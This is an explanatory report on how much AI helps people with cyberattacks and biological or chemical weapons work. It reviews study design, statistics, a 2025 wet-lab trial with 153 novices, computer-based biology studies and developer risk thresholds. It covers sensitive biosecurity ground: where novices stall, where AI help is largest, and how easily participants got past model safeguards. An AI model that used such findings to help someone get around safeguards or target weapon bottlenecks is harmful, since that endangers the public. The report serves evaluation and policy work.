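# AI uplift for cyberattacks and weapons development: the evidence, and the case for using the same capabilities in defence

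## What "uplift" means and how it is measured

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Researchers use the word mostly for dangerous tasks, such as developing biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons and attacking computer systems. The worry is that AI could let people without the necessary training do such work, or let skilled people do far more of it. The main AI companies have written safety policies that tie a model's release to evidence about uplift, and governments have begun to pass related laws. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, cite the EU AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most capable models, and laws in New York and California that require developers to report publicly on theirs. The same skills can also be used for defence, since someone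 who can find a flaw in a program can also repair it, but whether defenders gain more than attackers is a separate question from how large the gain is.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A chatbot that gives out a dangerous fact provides no uplift to someone who would have found it with a search engine a minute later. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference a counterfactual increase (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should ask whether a model widens what its users can do, instead of whether it ever produces dangerous content.

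Organisations use the word "uplift" more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that RAND, an American research organisation, uses it for any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Security Institute uses it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for one model's improvement over an earlier one. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because some uplift studies find no improvement.

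### Five choices behind every result

What a study can show depends on who gets the AI's help, what the researchers compare that help with, which task they set, which model they use, and whether its safeguards are on. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks a developer uses to limit harmful use.

Beginners and experts can gain very different amounts from the same model, so researchers have to say which they tested. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, required their biology participants to have taken at least one relevant college-level course but excluded anyone with a degree in the subject. A result for that group cannot be applied directly to a doctoral biologist, who starts much closer to success, or to someone with no science background.

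Studies usually compare people who use AI with a control group that has internet access but no AI. If participants are assigned at random, the study is a randomised controlled trial, and a difference between the groups is good evidence that AI caused it. Keeping the control group from using AI is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how developers report chemical and biological evaluations, warns that participants can use a commercial chatbot at home, and that performance bonuses give them a reason to. When control participants do this, the uplift looks smaller than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition in which the AI does the task alone. If the AI does as well alone as with a person, the person was only passing on its output.

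In studies of weapons development, researchers can hardly set participants the real task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a realistic trial could itself break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often use harmless tasks that call for similar skills, and must then judge how far the results apply to the dangerous task. Others ask participants only for a written plan, which doesn't show whether they could carry it out.

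A planning study can measure how much a model helps people write a plan from scratch or how much it helps them improve an existing one. Gupta and colleagues separate the two, since a model could be of little help with the first but useful for the second. One of their groups planned with a model, another planned without one, and another planned without a model on the first day and revised with one on the second. No group revised without a model, so some of the second-day improvement could come from the extra day's work.

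Of the choices in a trial's design, the model becomes outdated fastest. A large trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, and the developer has often replaced the model by the time the results appear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats each finding as evidence about one configuration of people, task and model, rather than about AI in general. Developers can also update a model during a trial, so that early and late participants use different tools.

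Researchers can test a model with its safeguards on, to measure the help an ordinary customer gets, or with them off, to measure the help it could give someone who found a way past them. Both methods are legitimate, but a low result with safeguards on may reflect good filters on a very capable model. For an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control, the result without safeguards is more informative because users can remove them.

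### From benchmarks to observed misuse

In studies of hacking, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let an attacker in, and an exploit is a means of using that flaw. A patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability once installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers are already using when it becomes publicly known.

The easiest evidence to gather comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that evaluators use to score models. In hacking, many are capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver has to find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. Benchmarks are quick to repeat, and they show what a model knows or can do, but no human takes part. Scores come out too high when the test material was in the model's training data, as Bengio and colleagues note, and too low when the model gets stuck where any human helper would have seen the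 way forward.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), they concluded that most existing tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected other stages of an attack, such as staying undetected. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, stops as soon as the harmful content appears, and that the reports seldom cover what the same testers could have done with a search engine.

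Human trials include both the person and the comparison, but they are slow, expensive and usually small. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people running them, the median had 110 participants. Volunteers working for a few hours or days on a harmless task also imperfectly represent a determined attacker who has a year to work.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which an attack can run from start to finish. The attack is often carried out by an AI agent, a model that runs tools and takes many steps by itself towards a goal. Tests on a range can show whether an agent can keep track of a long operation, which short challenges cannot. But a simulated network has only the defences its designers built into it, and testing an agent alone does not measure how much it would help a human attacker.

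Observed misuse is the most realistic evidence but the hardest to interpret, because there is no control group. If attacks increase after a model's release, AI may be the reason, or defenders may have become better at noticing attacks. Bengio and colleagues judge that incident reports rarely allow a confident answer. The record is also incomplete, since companies can monitor their own services but not what people do offline with an open-weight model. A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

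### Doubling, percentage points and chains of steps

If 5% of a control group completes a task and 10% of the AI group does, the AI group's success rate is double the control group's, but also five percentage points higher, or five more people in every hundred. A reader who sees only one of these comparisons can easily get the wrong impression.

Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, so 1 means no uplift and the example gives 2. Ratios let readers compare studies that score people in different ways, but they hide the starting point, because a rise from 50% to 100% also gives 2. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that AI has made a previously impossible task possible. This warning needs careful interpretation in a small trial, because a control group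 of 20 with no successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

Dangerous projects also tend to consist of many steps, all of which have to work. If a project has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI raises the chance of success on one step to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 6%. A study of that step alone would show a striking improvement, even though the project would still fail about 94% of the time. If AI raised all five steps to 90%, the chance of completing the project would be about 59%.

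Being able to try again raises the chance of success even without any gain in skill. Someone who notices each failure and gets a second attempt at each of the five steps has a 75% chance per step and about a 24% chance overall. Trying again is often easier on a computer than in a laboratory, which is one reason to be wary of applying hacking results to biology. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where more people can mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. They also look for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers most often get stuck. If one step has a 1% chance of success, even perfect help with the other four leaves the overall chance at 1%.

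### What a null result can and cannot show

A difference between two groups may be due to chance. To judge this, researchers calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they saw if AI had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A higher value means the data do not rule out chance, but it does not show that AI had no effect.

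A trial can easily miss a real effect, such as the doubling from 5% to 10%. With 50 people in each group, the expected result is two or three successes in one group and five in the other, and the trial would detect that difference less than one time in five. Raising the chance of detection, called the study's power, to four in five would take more than 400 people per group, several times the size of a typical uplift study.

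Two early studies of biological attack planning had this difficulty. Both appeared in January 2024 and tested models that are now several generations old.

In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 three-person teams had seven weeks to plan a fictional attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Specialists in biology and security scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. The AI teams averaged 3.30 and the internet-only teams 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No plan reached the scale's "satisfactory" band. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not assist with such planning.

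Twelve plans are too few to support a conclusion that firm. The published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. One of the models refused so many questions that its teams fell back on ordinary searching, so the study partly measured the effect of safeguards. Differences between the teams also seem to have mattered more than access to AI. Three extra teams with unusual mixes of skills all had access to a model, yet one produced the highest-scoring plan in the study and another produced the lowest.

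OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with more people and shorter tasks. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions alone in sessions of up to five hours. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 added 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard one, so the experts' larger gain may be partly due to the version they used as well as to their training.

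Whether the results counted as significant depended on a statistical correction. A study that makes many comparisons will get some low p-values by luck, so OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed nothing else. It read the results as a sign that GPT-4 might help experts find information, and acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both RAND and OpenAI may have overstated their conclusions.

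Specialists still disagree about how strict statistical tests should be. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they recommend lenient corrections and studies large enough to detect a worrying effect 95% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 to claim a new effect. With the same number of participants, this stricter threshold misses more real effects. Both recommend reporting the size of the effect and the range of values consistent with the data, which is more useful to readers than only stating whether the result is significant.

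To claim safety, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any uplift above a maximum acceptable level set in advance. Neither 2024 study ran such a test, and neither involved laboratory work. A 2025 trial with 153 novices did include laboratory work.

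## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About half of them had AI models to help, and the rest had only the internet. It was the largest and longest public trial of whether AI helps untrained people in a wet lab, which is a laboratory where people handle real biological material, as opposed to work done on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the results the following February. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

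By early 2025 AI models had begun to beat specialists on written biology tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and helped to run the trial, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Nobody knew how much such models would help a person who had never worked in a laboratory.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

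Hong and colleagues recruited people from the Boston area who had done no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on work. Uplift researchers use "novice" to mean someone like this, with little or no training in the field tested. About four in five participants were undergraduates. Half came from a biological science, so many knew some theory.

The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Blocked answers are therefore unlikely to explain a low result, whereas refusals probably contributed to the result of RAND's 2024 study.

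The internet-only group could search the web, watch YouTube, read journals and textbooks, and read forums without posting on them. The researchers blocked AI tools for this group, including the AI summaries in search results. Nobody in either group could email or message an outsider for help. All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before they were randomly assigned to a group. In the exit survey, four people in the internet-only group said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

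There were 39 four-hour sessions. Staff trained the participants in safety, but for each task gave them a goal and no instructions. The participants had to find a method themselves, work out the equipment and pick supplies from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring out very small amounts of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Hong and colleagues call cell culture, cloning and virus production the core sequence because together they model the essential path for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. All the tasks were harmless stand-ins. The virus used does not cause disease, and the researchers chose materials so that the product of one task was of no use in the next. They also simplified the cloning, and participants didn't have to obtain materials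 or set up a laboratory. A person who completed all three core tasks therefore showed three separate skills, but did not show that they could make a virus from beginning to end.

The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. The main measure, which the team had registered before the trial began, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

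### Four people against five

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence, or 5.2%. In the internet-only group five of the 76 did, or 6.6%. Hong and colleagues also reported the success rate for each task:

| Task | AI group | Internet only | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.06 |
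| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The p-values come from a one-sided test of whether the AI group did better, so they are above 0.5 in the two rows where that group did slightly worse.

Cell culture came closest to showing a clear effect. The AI group succeeded more often, about six days sooner, and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet-only group (p = 0.025). That is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Hong and colleagues did not correct for having tested four tasks. A Bonferroni correction like the one OpenAI used in 2024 would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, which the result would not have met. The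 difference in speed makes a real benefit in cell culture more believable, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same people.

The trial turned out to be too small because success rates were lower than expected. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. Only 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded, so the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a success rate of about 12% in the AI group.

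Outside forecasters had also been too optimistic. A panel of specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. The results count against their forecast of AI's effect if it is stated as a difference in success rates, but not if it is stated as a ratio. They expected a gain of 15 percentage points, which is very unlikely given that the range of values consistent with the data runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. They also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the corresponding range of 0.24 to 2.62. When so few people succeed in either group, a trial can rule out a large rise in the number of successful novices but can barely narrow the range for the ratio.

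### What an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 rules out

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they added after the planned ones. The model assumes that the effects of AI on the different tasks resemble one another to some degree, so that evidence from one task sharpens the estimate for the rest, and it allows for some participants being more able than others. Its best estimate is that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. (The upper end happens to match that of the range for the core sequence, but the two ranges describe different quantities.)

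The interval makes it unlikely that the AI models of mid-2025 made novices three or more times as likely to succeed at such a task. It does not exclude a doubling, which many people would find worrying. It is also compatible with no effect, or with AI reducing the chance of success by up to about a quarter, although the probability that AI helped is about 86% under the statistical model.

The figure of 1.42 applies to one task. For the sequence of three core tasks, the same model estimates a factor of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The factor would be nearly 2.9 if the three tasks were independent and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, but the AI group did slightly worse at cloning, one of the three.

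Both intervals reflect the uncertainty from studying a limited number of people and tasks, but not the differences between the trial and the situation people worry about. An attacker could have more time, more motivation, a better model or software built to help with laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. METR reports that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, which seems about the right adjustment for evidence like this.

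### Further along, but seldom finished

A pass-or-fail measure doesn't distinguish a person who never started from one who failed at the last step, so Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. The exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary gives the count as 16 of 17.) A second statistical model estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

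The result of 21 out of 22 is less conclusive than it sounds, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the four before it. An early lead therefore reappears at every later step unless the other group catches up. The team had also registered a halfway mark for each task in advance, and the evidence on that measure is more mixed. The AI group was ahead in cell culture, cloning and RNA quantification, but not in virus production, where about 13% of each group reached the mark.

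Still, the pattern fits how participants used the models. Many of the obstacles come at the start of a task, when a novice has to find out what the goal means and what to ask for. In cloning, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but it did not submit a correct request any sooner.

How much this lead matters depends on whether the participants who got further would have succeeded with more than eight weeks. If so, the trial understates how much they were helped. If they had reached a step they could not get past, their lead matters little.

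### Unskilled hands

One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A model can describe how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, but a beginner may still hold the instrument wrongly or fail to recognise the cells. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, often stops untrained people in biology, and that there is a large gap between describing a dangerous agent and making one.

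They tried to measure that gap directly in a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only group and three in the AI group finished. If o1 made no difference, at least three of the four finishers would still be in the AI group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four. A final laboratory check failed to confirm one result in each group, leaving two confirmed in the internet-only group and three in the AI group.

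Specialists also stepped in when participants got stuck, so the pilot doesn't show what novices can do unaided. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe it as too small to be conclusive, and their more useful findings come from watching people work. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a model through voice and video, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. Most volunteers found the voice and video distracting and went back to reading text. The o1 model didn't seem to make the same mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

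Both the AI group and the internet-only group named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are better taught by demonstration than by text. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Heavier users of AI did not clearly do better in cell culture. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask a model what has gone wrong.

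Those facts fit the tacit-knowledge explanation, but they also fit Hong and colleagues' suggestion that novices don't know how to get good answers. Experts write the questions in biology benchmarks and use technical language. A beginner asks vaguer questions and may not notice when the reply is wrong.

The success rates fit poorly with the view that manual skill is the main barrier. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Fewer than one in five succeeded at cloning, although it involves a good deal of planning that a person can do at a computer.

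Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, who work with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, published in October 2026. They object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from pipetting to a veteran scientist's judgment, and they arrange the skills by how long each takes to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Running a whole procedure in the right order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is an obstacle for novices, but argue that the simplest route to harm doesn't require it.

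Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary laboratory skills are within reach. They point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year, some of them still at school, enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. These numbers show that many people can learn the skills when they have teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask. The trial is better evidence about a lone beginner, who has none of those. It supports their argument on cell culture, but less so on virus production, where 12% of the internet-only group succeeded. Their claim about the simplest route to harm is the hardest for outsiders to check, because nobody can responsibly publish the details or run the test.

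### Bad advice

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often got the details of cloning wrong. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. (This is not the Rodriguez who led the Google DeepMind study of cyberattacks.)

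The researchers looked closely at one decision in the cloning task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right materials from a set and the right method for putting them together. Both choices depend on reading and reasoning, so a language model should be most useful there.

Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Twelve people went on to succeed, which is 20% of the 60 or 21% of the 56. On these figures, nearly everyone who requested materials seems to have had a sound plan and most of them then failed at the lab work, which would be strong evidence that tacit knowledge matters.

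But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used a wrong combination, and another four had used the right materials with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41%, about twice the rate calculated from the original count.

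Of the 60 people, 48 failed. Thirty-one of them had a plan that could not have worked however skilled they were, and the other 17 had a workable plan. Lack of hands-on skill therefore cannot have been the only reason people failed at this task.

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit on the share of novices who would succeed if given a correct plan, and acknowledge that those with the wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 who had a correct plan were not a random sample. They had either chosen well or recognised good advice, and people who are careful at a computer are probably more careful at a bench too.

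Using each person's last attempt may push the figure up further. Someone who had a workable plan, failed at the bench and then switched to a worse plan would count as a planning failure, even though they first failed at the lab work. The sample is also small, and 12 successes out of 29 are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 59%.

A rough calculation shows how much the bad plans could have lowered the AI group's success rate. If the 31 people with bad plans had begun with workable ones and done as well at the bench as the other 29, about 25 people would have succeeded. That is 32% of the whole AI group, compared with the 16% who did succeed and the 18% in the internet-only group. If the 31 had done half as well, the total would have been about 18 people, or 23%, which is not far above the internet-only rate. If they would all have failed even with workable plans, the total would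 have stayed at 12.

Better advice on cloning could have raised the trial's main result, the share of the AI group that completed the core sequence, to 18% at most. Virus production was a separate task with its own materials, and only 14 of the group's 77 participants succeeded at it. Even if all 77 had succeeded at cloning, no more than those 14 could have completed the sequence. That limit is well above the 5.2% who did complete it, but below the 27% that the forecasters expected.

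A notebook that lists the wrong materials shows a failed plan, but not whether the model suggested that plan or the participant ignored better advice. The conversations help, because they contain frequent wrong answers from the models. However, the counts of 60, 33, 29 and 12 cover only the AI group. To tell whether the models misled people or merely failed to correct them, we would also need to know how many of the internet-only group had workable plans. That group had a slightly higher success rate at cloning without AI, so the models can't have been of much use.

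Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the low uplift "may be partly attributable to model mistakes", which is a more modest claim than some summaries of the dispute suggest. The evidence supports that claim, but tacit knowledge may still account for a good part of the rest.

The distinction matters because new models give better advice but don't improve a novice's manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. That seems likely, at least in cloning, where the errors were most damaging. But it is still a prediction about people based on the quality of a model's answers, and the 2025 trial showed that such predictions can be far wrong.

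### Slower than the models

The obvious way to find out is to run the trial again with current models. Active Site has committed to repeating it, but doing so takes time.

Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running, according to METR. The AI group could use two of them, but only late in the trial, with GPT-5 arriving about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The published results therefore describe a changing mix of models. The last session was in August 2025. The paper came out six months later, and the study of the models' mistakes came out more than 14 months after that session.

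Luca Righetti, the trial's co-author at METR, says that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for a trial of this kind. He proposes running large trials separately from releases, about twice a year, and using them to check whether the quicker benchmarks measure the right thing. Based on their pilot at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest using a few large laboratory studies to find exactly where AI helps, then building tests of those points that evaluators can repeat on every new model.

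A trial every six months would leave gaps, which are acceptable under METR's proposal only if the company can undo its decision. If a trial finds that a model offered through a company's own website is more dangerous than anyone thought, the company can tighten the safeguards, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. A company can't undo the release of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

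The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for a well-known virology benchmark and $2.9 million for a broader biology one. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model on the same participants adds little. Money was less scarce than people who could organise the trial, four of whom worked on it full time for more than a year. Reading the conversations to find the bad advice takes still more labour.

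The same lessons include the caution that the result covers only novices doing known procedures. Experts using AI to design something new are a separate worry and are harder to study, because there are fewer of them to recruit, their backgrounds differ more, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before. Righetti also thinks companies should have their safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters take months to build and the trial's results will come late.

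Most public studies of people using AI for biology have avoided the laboratory altogether and set tasks that participants can finish on a computer.

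## Biology and chemistry tasks on a computer

AI has helped novices far more with biology problems on a computer than it did in the 2025 laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems and found that AI more than tripled their accuracy. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" means useful for both protective and harmful purposes.) The study came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Participants could use several of the same models as the novices in the laboratory trial, so better models are unlikely to explain the larger effect.

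In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn against directly comparing effect sizes from studies with such different tasks. But they too conclude that AI currently helps more with digital than physical work.

### Novices with AI against experts without it

All 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one long task, either with or without AI. The eight task sets covered general knowledge of biology, laboratory troubleshooting and programming for DNA design, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

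AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, though they still got more than four in five answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. At 5% accuracy, a person gets one answer right for every 19 wrong. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, roughly three and a half times the starting figure. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which would correspond to an accuracy of between 12% and 27%. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

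Six of the eight task sets depended mainly on the same ten people. Participants alternated between the two conditions, which prevents differences in ability from distorting the comparison, but ten people are a narrow sample of novices. Some participants had also tested language models before, so people new to chatbots might have gained less.

Experts working without AI were also scored on four of the task sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. In virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, while experts scored 22%. On questions about human pathogens, novices scored 10% with the internet and 41% with AI, while experts scored 31%. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 33% against 25% for novices with AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have scored higher with more time. Novices without AI hardly improved as they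 kept working, so extra time alone doesn't explain the AI group's scores. The comparison also leaves out experts who use AI.

On one long virology task, novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, which is no clear difference. The researchers had given every participant the published paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because nobody had to search for the key source. If so, much of AI's value to a novice lies in finding the right information. However, the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the result is hard to interpret.

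The models had their usual safeguards, yet 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't distinguish people who never met a refusal from people who got around one. The tasks were also test questions, many of which a developer may want its model to answer.

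### When the person is the bottleneck

On most of the task sets, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who used AI. It scored 49% to their 25% in molecular biology, and about 60% to their 42% on a set of biology research questions.

Part of this gap comes from choosing the best model after seeing the results, whereas a novice with several chatbots didn't know which one to copy. On the questions about human pathogens, novices with AI scored almost exactly as well as the average model.

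The rest seems to come from how people used the models' answers. About 83% of participants tried to verify them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Checking helps only if a person can recognise a wrong answer, which is hard for novices and increasingly hard for experts too. A participant who rejects a correct answer because it looks odd does worse on that question than the model would have alone.

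Novices with AI beat every model on one benchmark, a collection of very hard questions called *Humanity's Last Exam*, scoring 28% against the best model's 21%. This result doesn't prove that people add something the models lack, because a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for the benchmark early.

If people are limiting what the models can achieve, uplift can grow without any new model, as users learn when to trust the answers or as AI agents take over more of the work. An uplift trial then measures how well people used AI at the time, and the model's score when working without them may be a better guide to what they will manage later.

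This applies to tasks that end with an answer on a screen. In the laboratory, a person still has to do the experiment, and simply following the model's advice works less well when that advice is often wrong, as the novices who attempted cloning in 2025 found.

### Two thresholds for dangerous help

Developers' safety policies set ability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

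In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model passed CB-1. It applied the corresponding protections anyway, including filters that check conversations as they happen. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

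CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon that could do far more harm than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In April it covered any model that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this definition taken literally, because they make such teams more productive. It said it would probably revise the wording.

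By June it had done so. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording is clearer, but a model described as "below CB-2" can still pose a serious danger. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but that it could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

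### Trials with trained biologists

Much of the public evidence on trained biologists comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind, in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days on a written plan. It listed none for Google DeepMind or for OpenAI, whose GPT-4 trial was by then 18 months old.

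To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence and asked them to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. Each person had 16 hours over three days. Twelve used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

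The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus 4.6 group 6.6. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 as notable, and neither group reached that threshold. Anthropic also reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures. Any critical failure makes a protocol fail, so in that sense the model's help didn't change the outcome, though someone with the right knowledge could correct two failures more easily than six.

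With groups this small, a difference of one failure may mean little. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, better than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group had four days instead of three to use its 16 hours, which may explain the difference.

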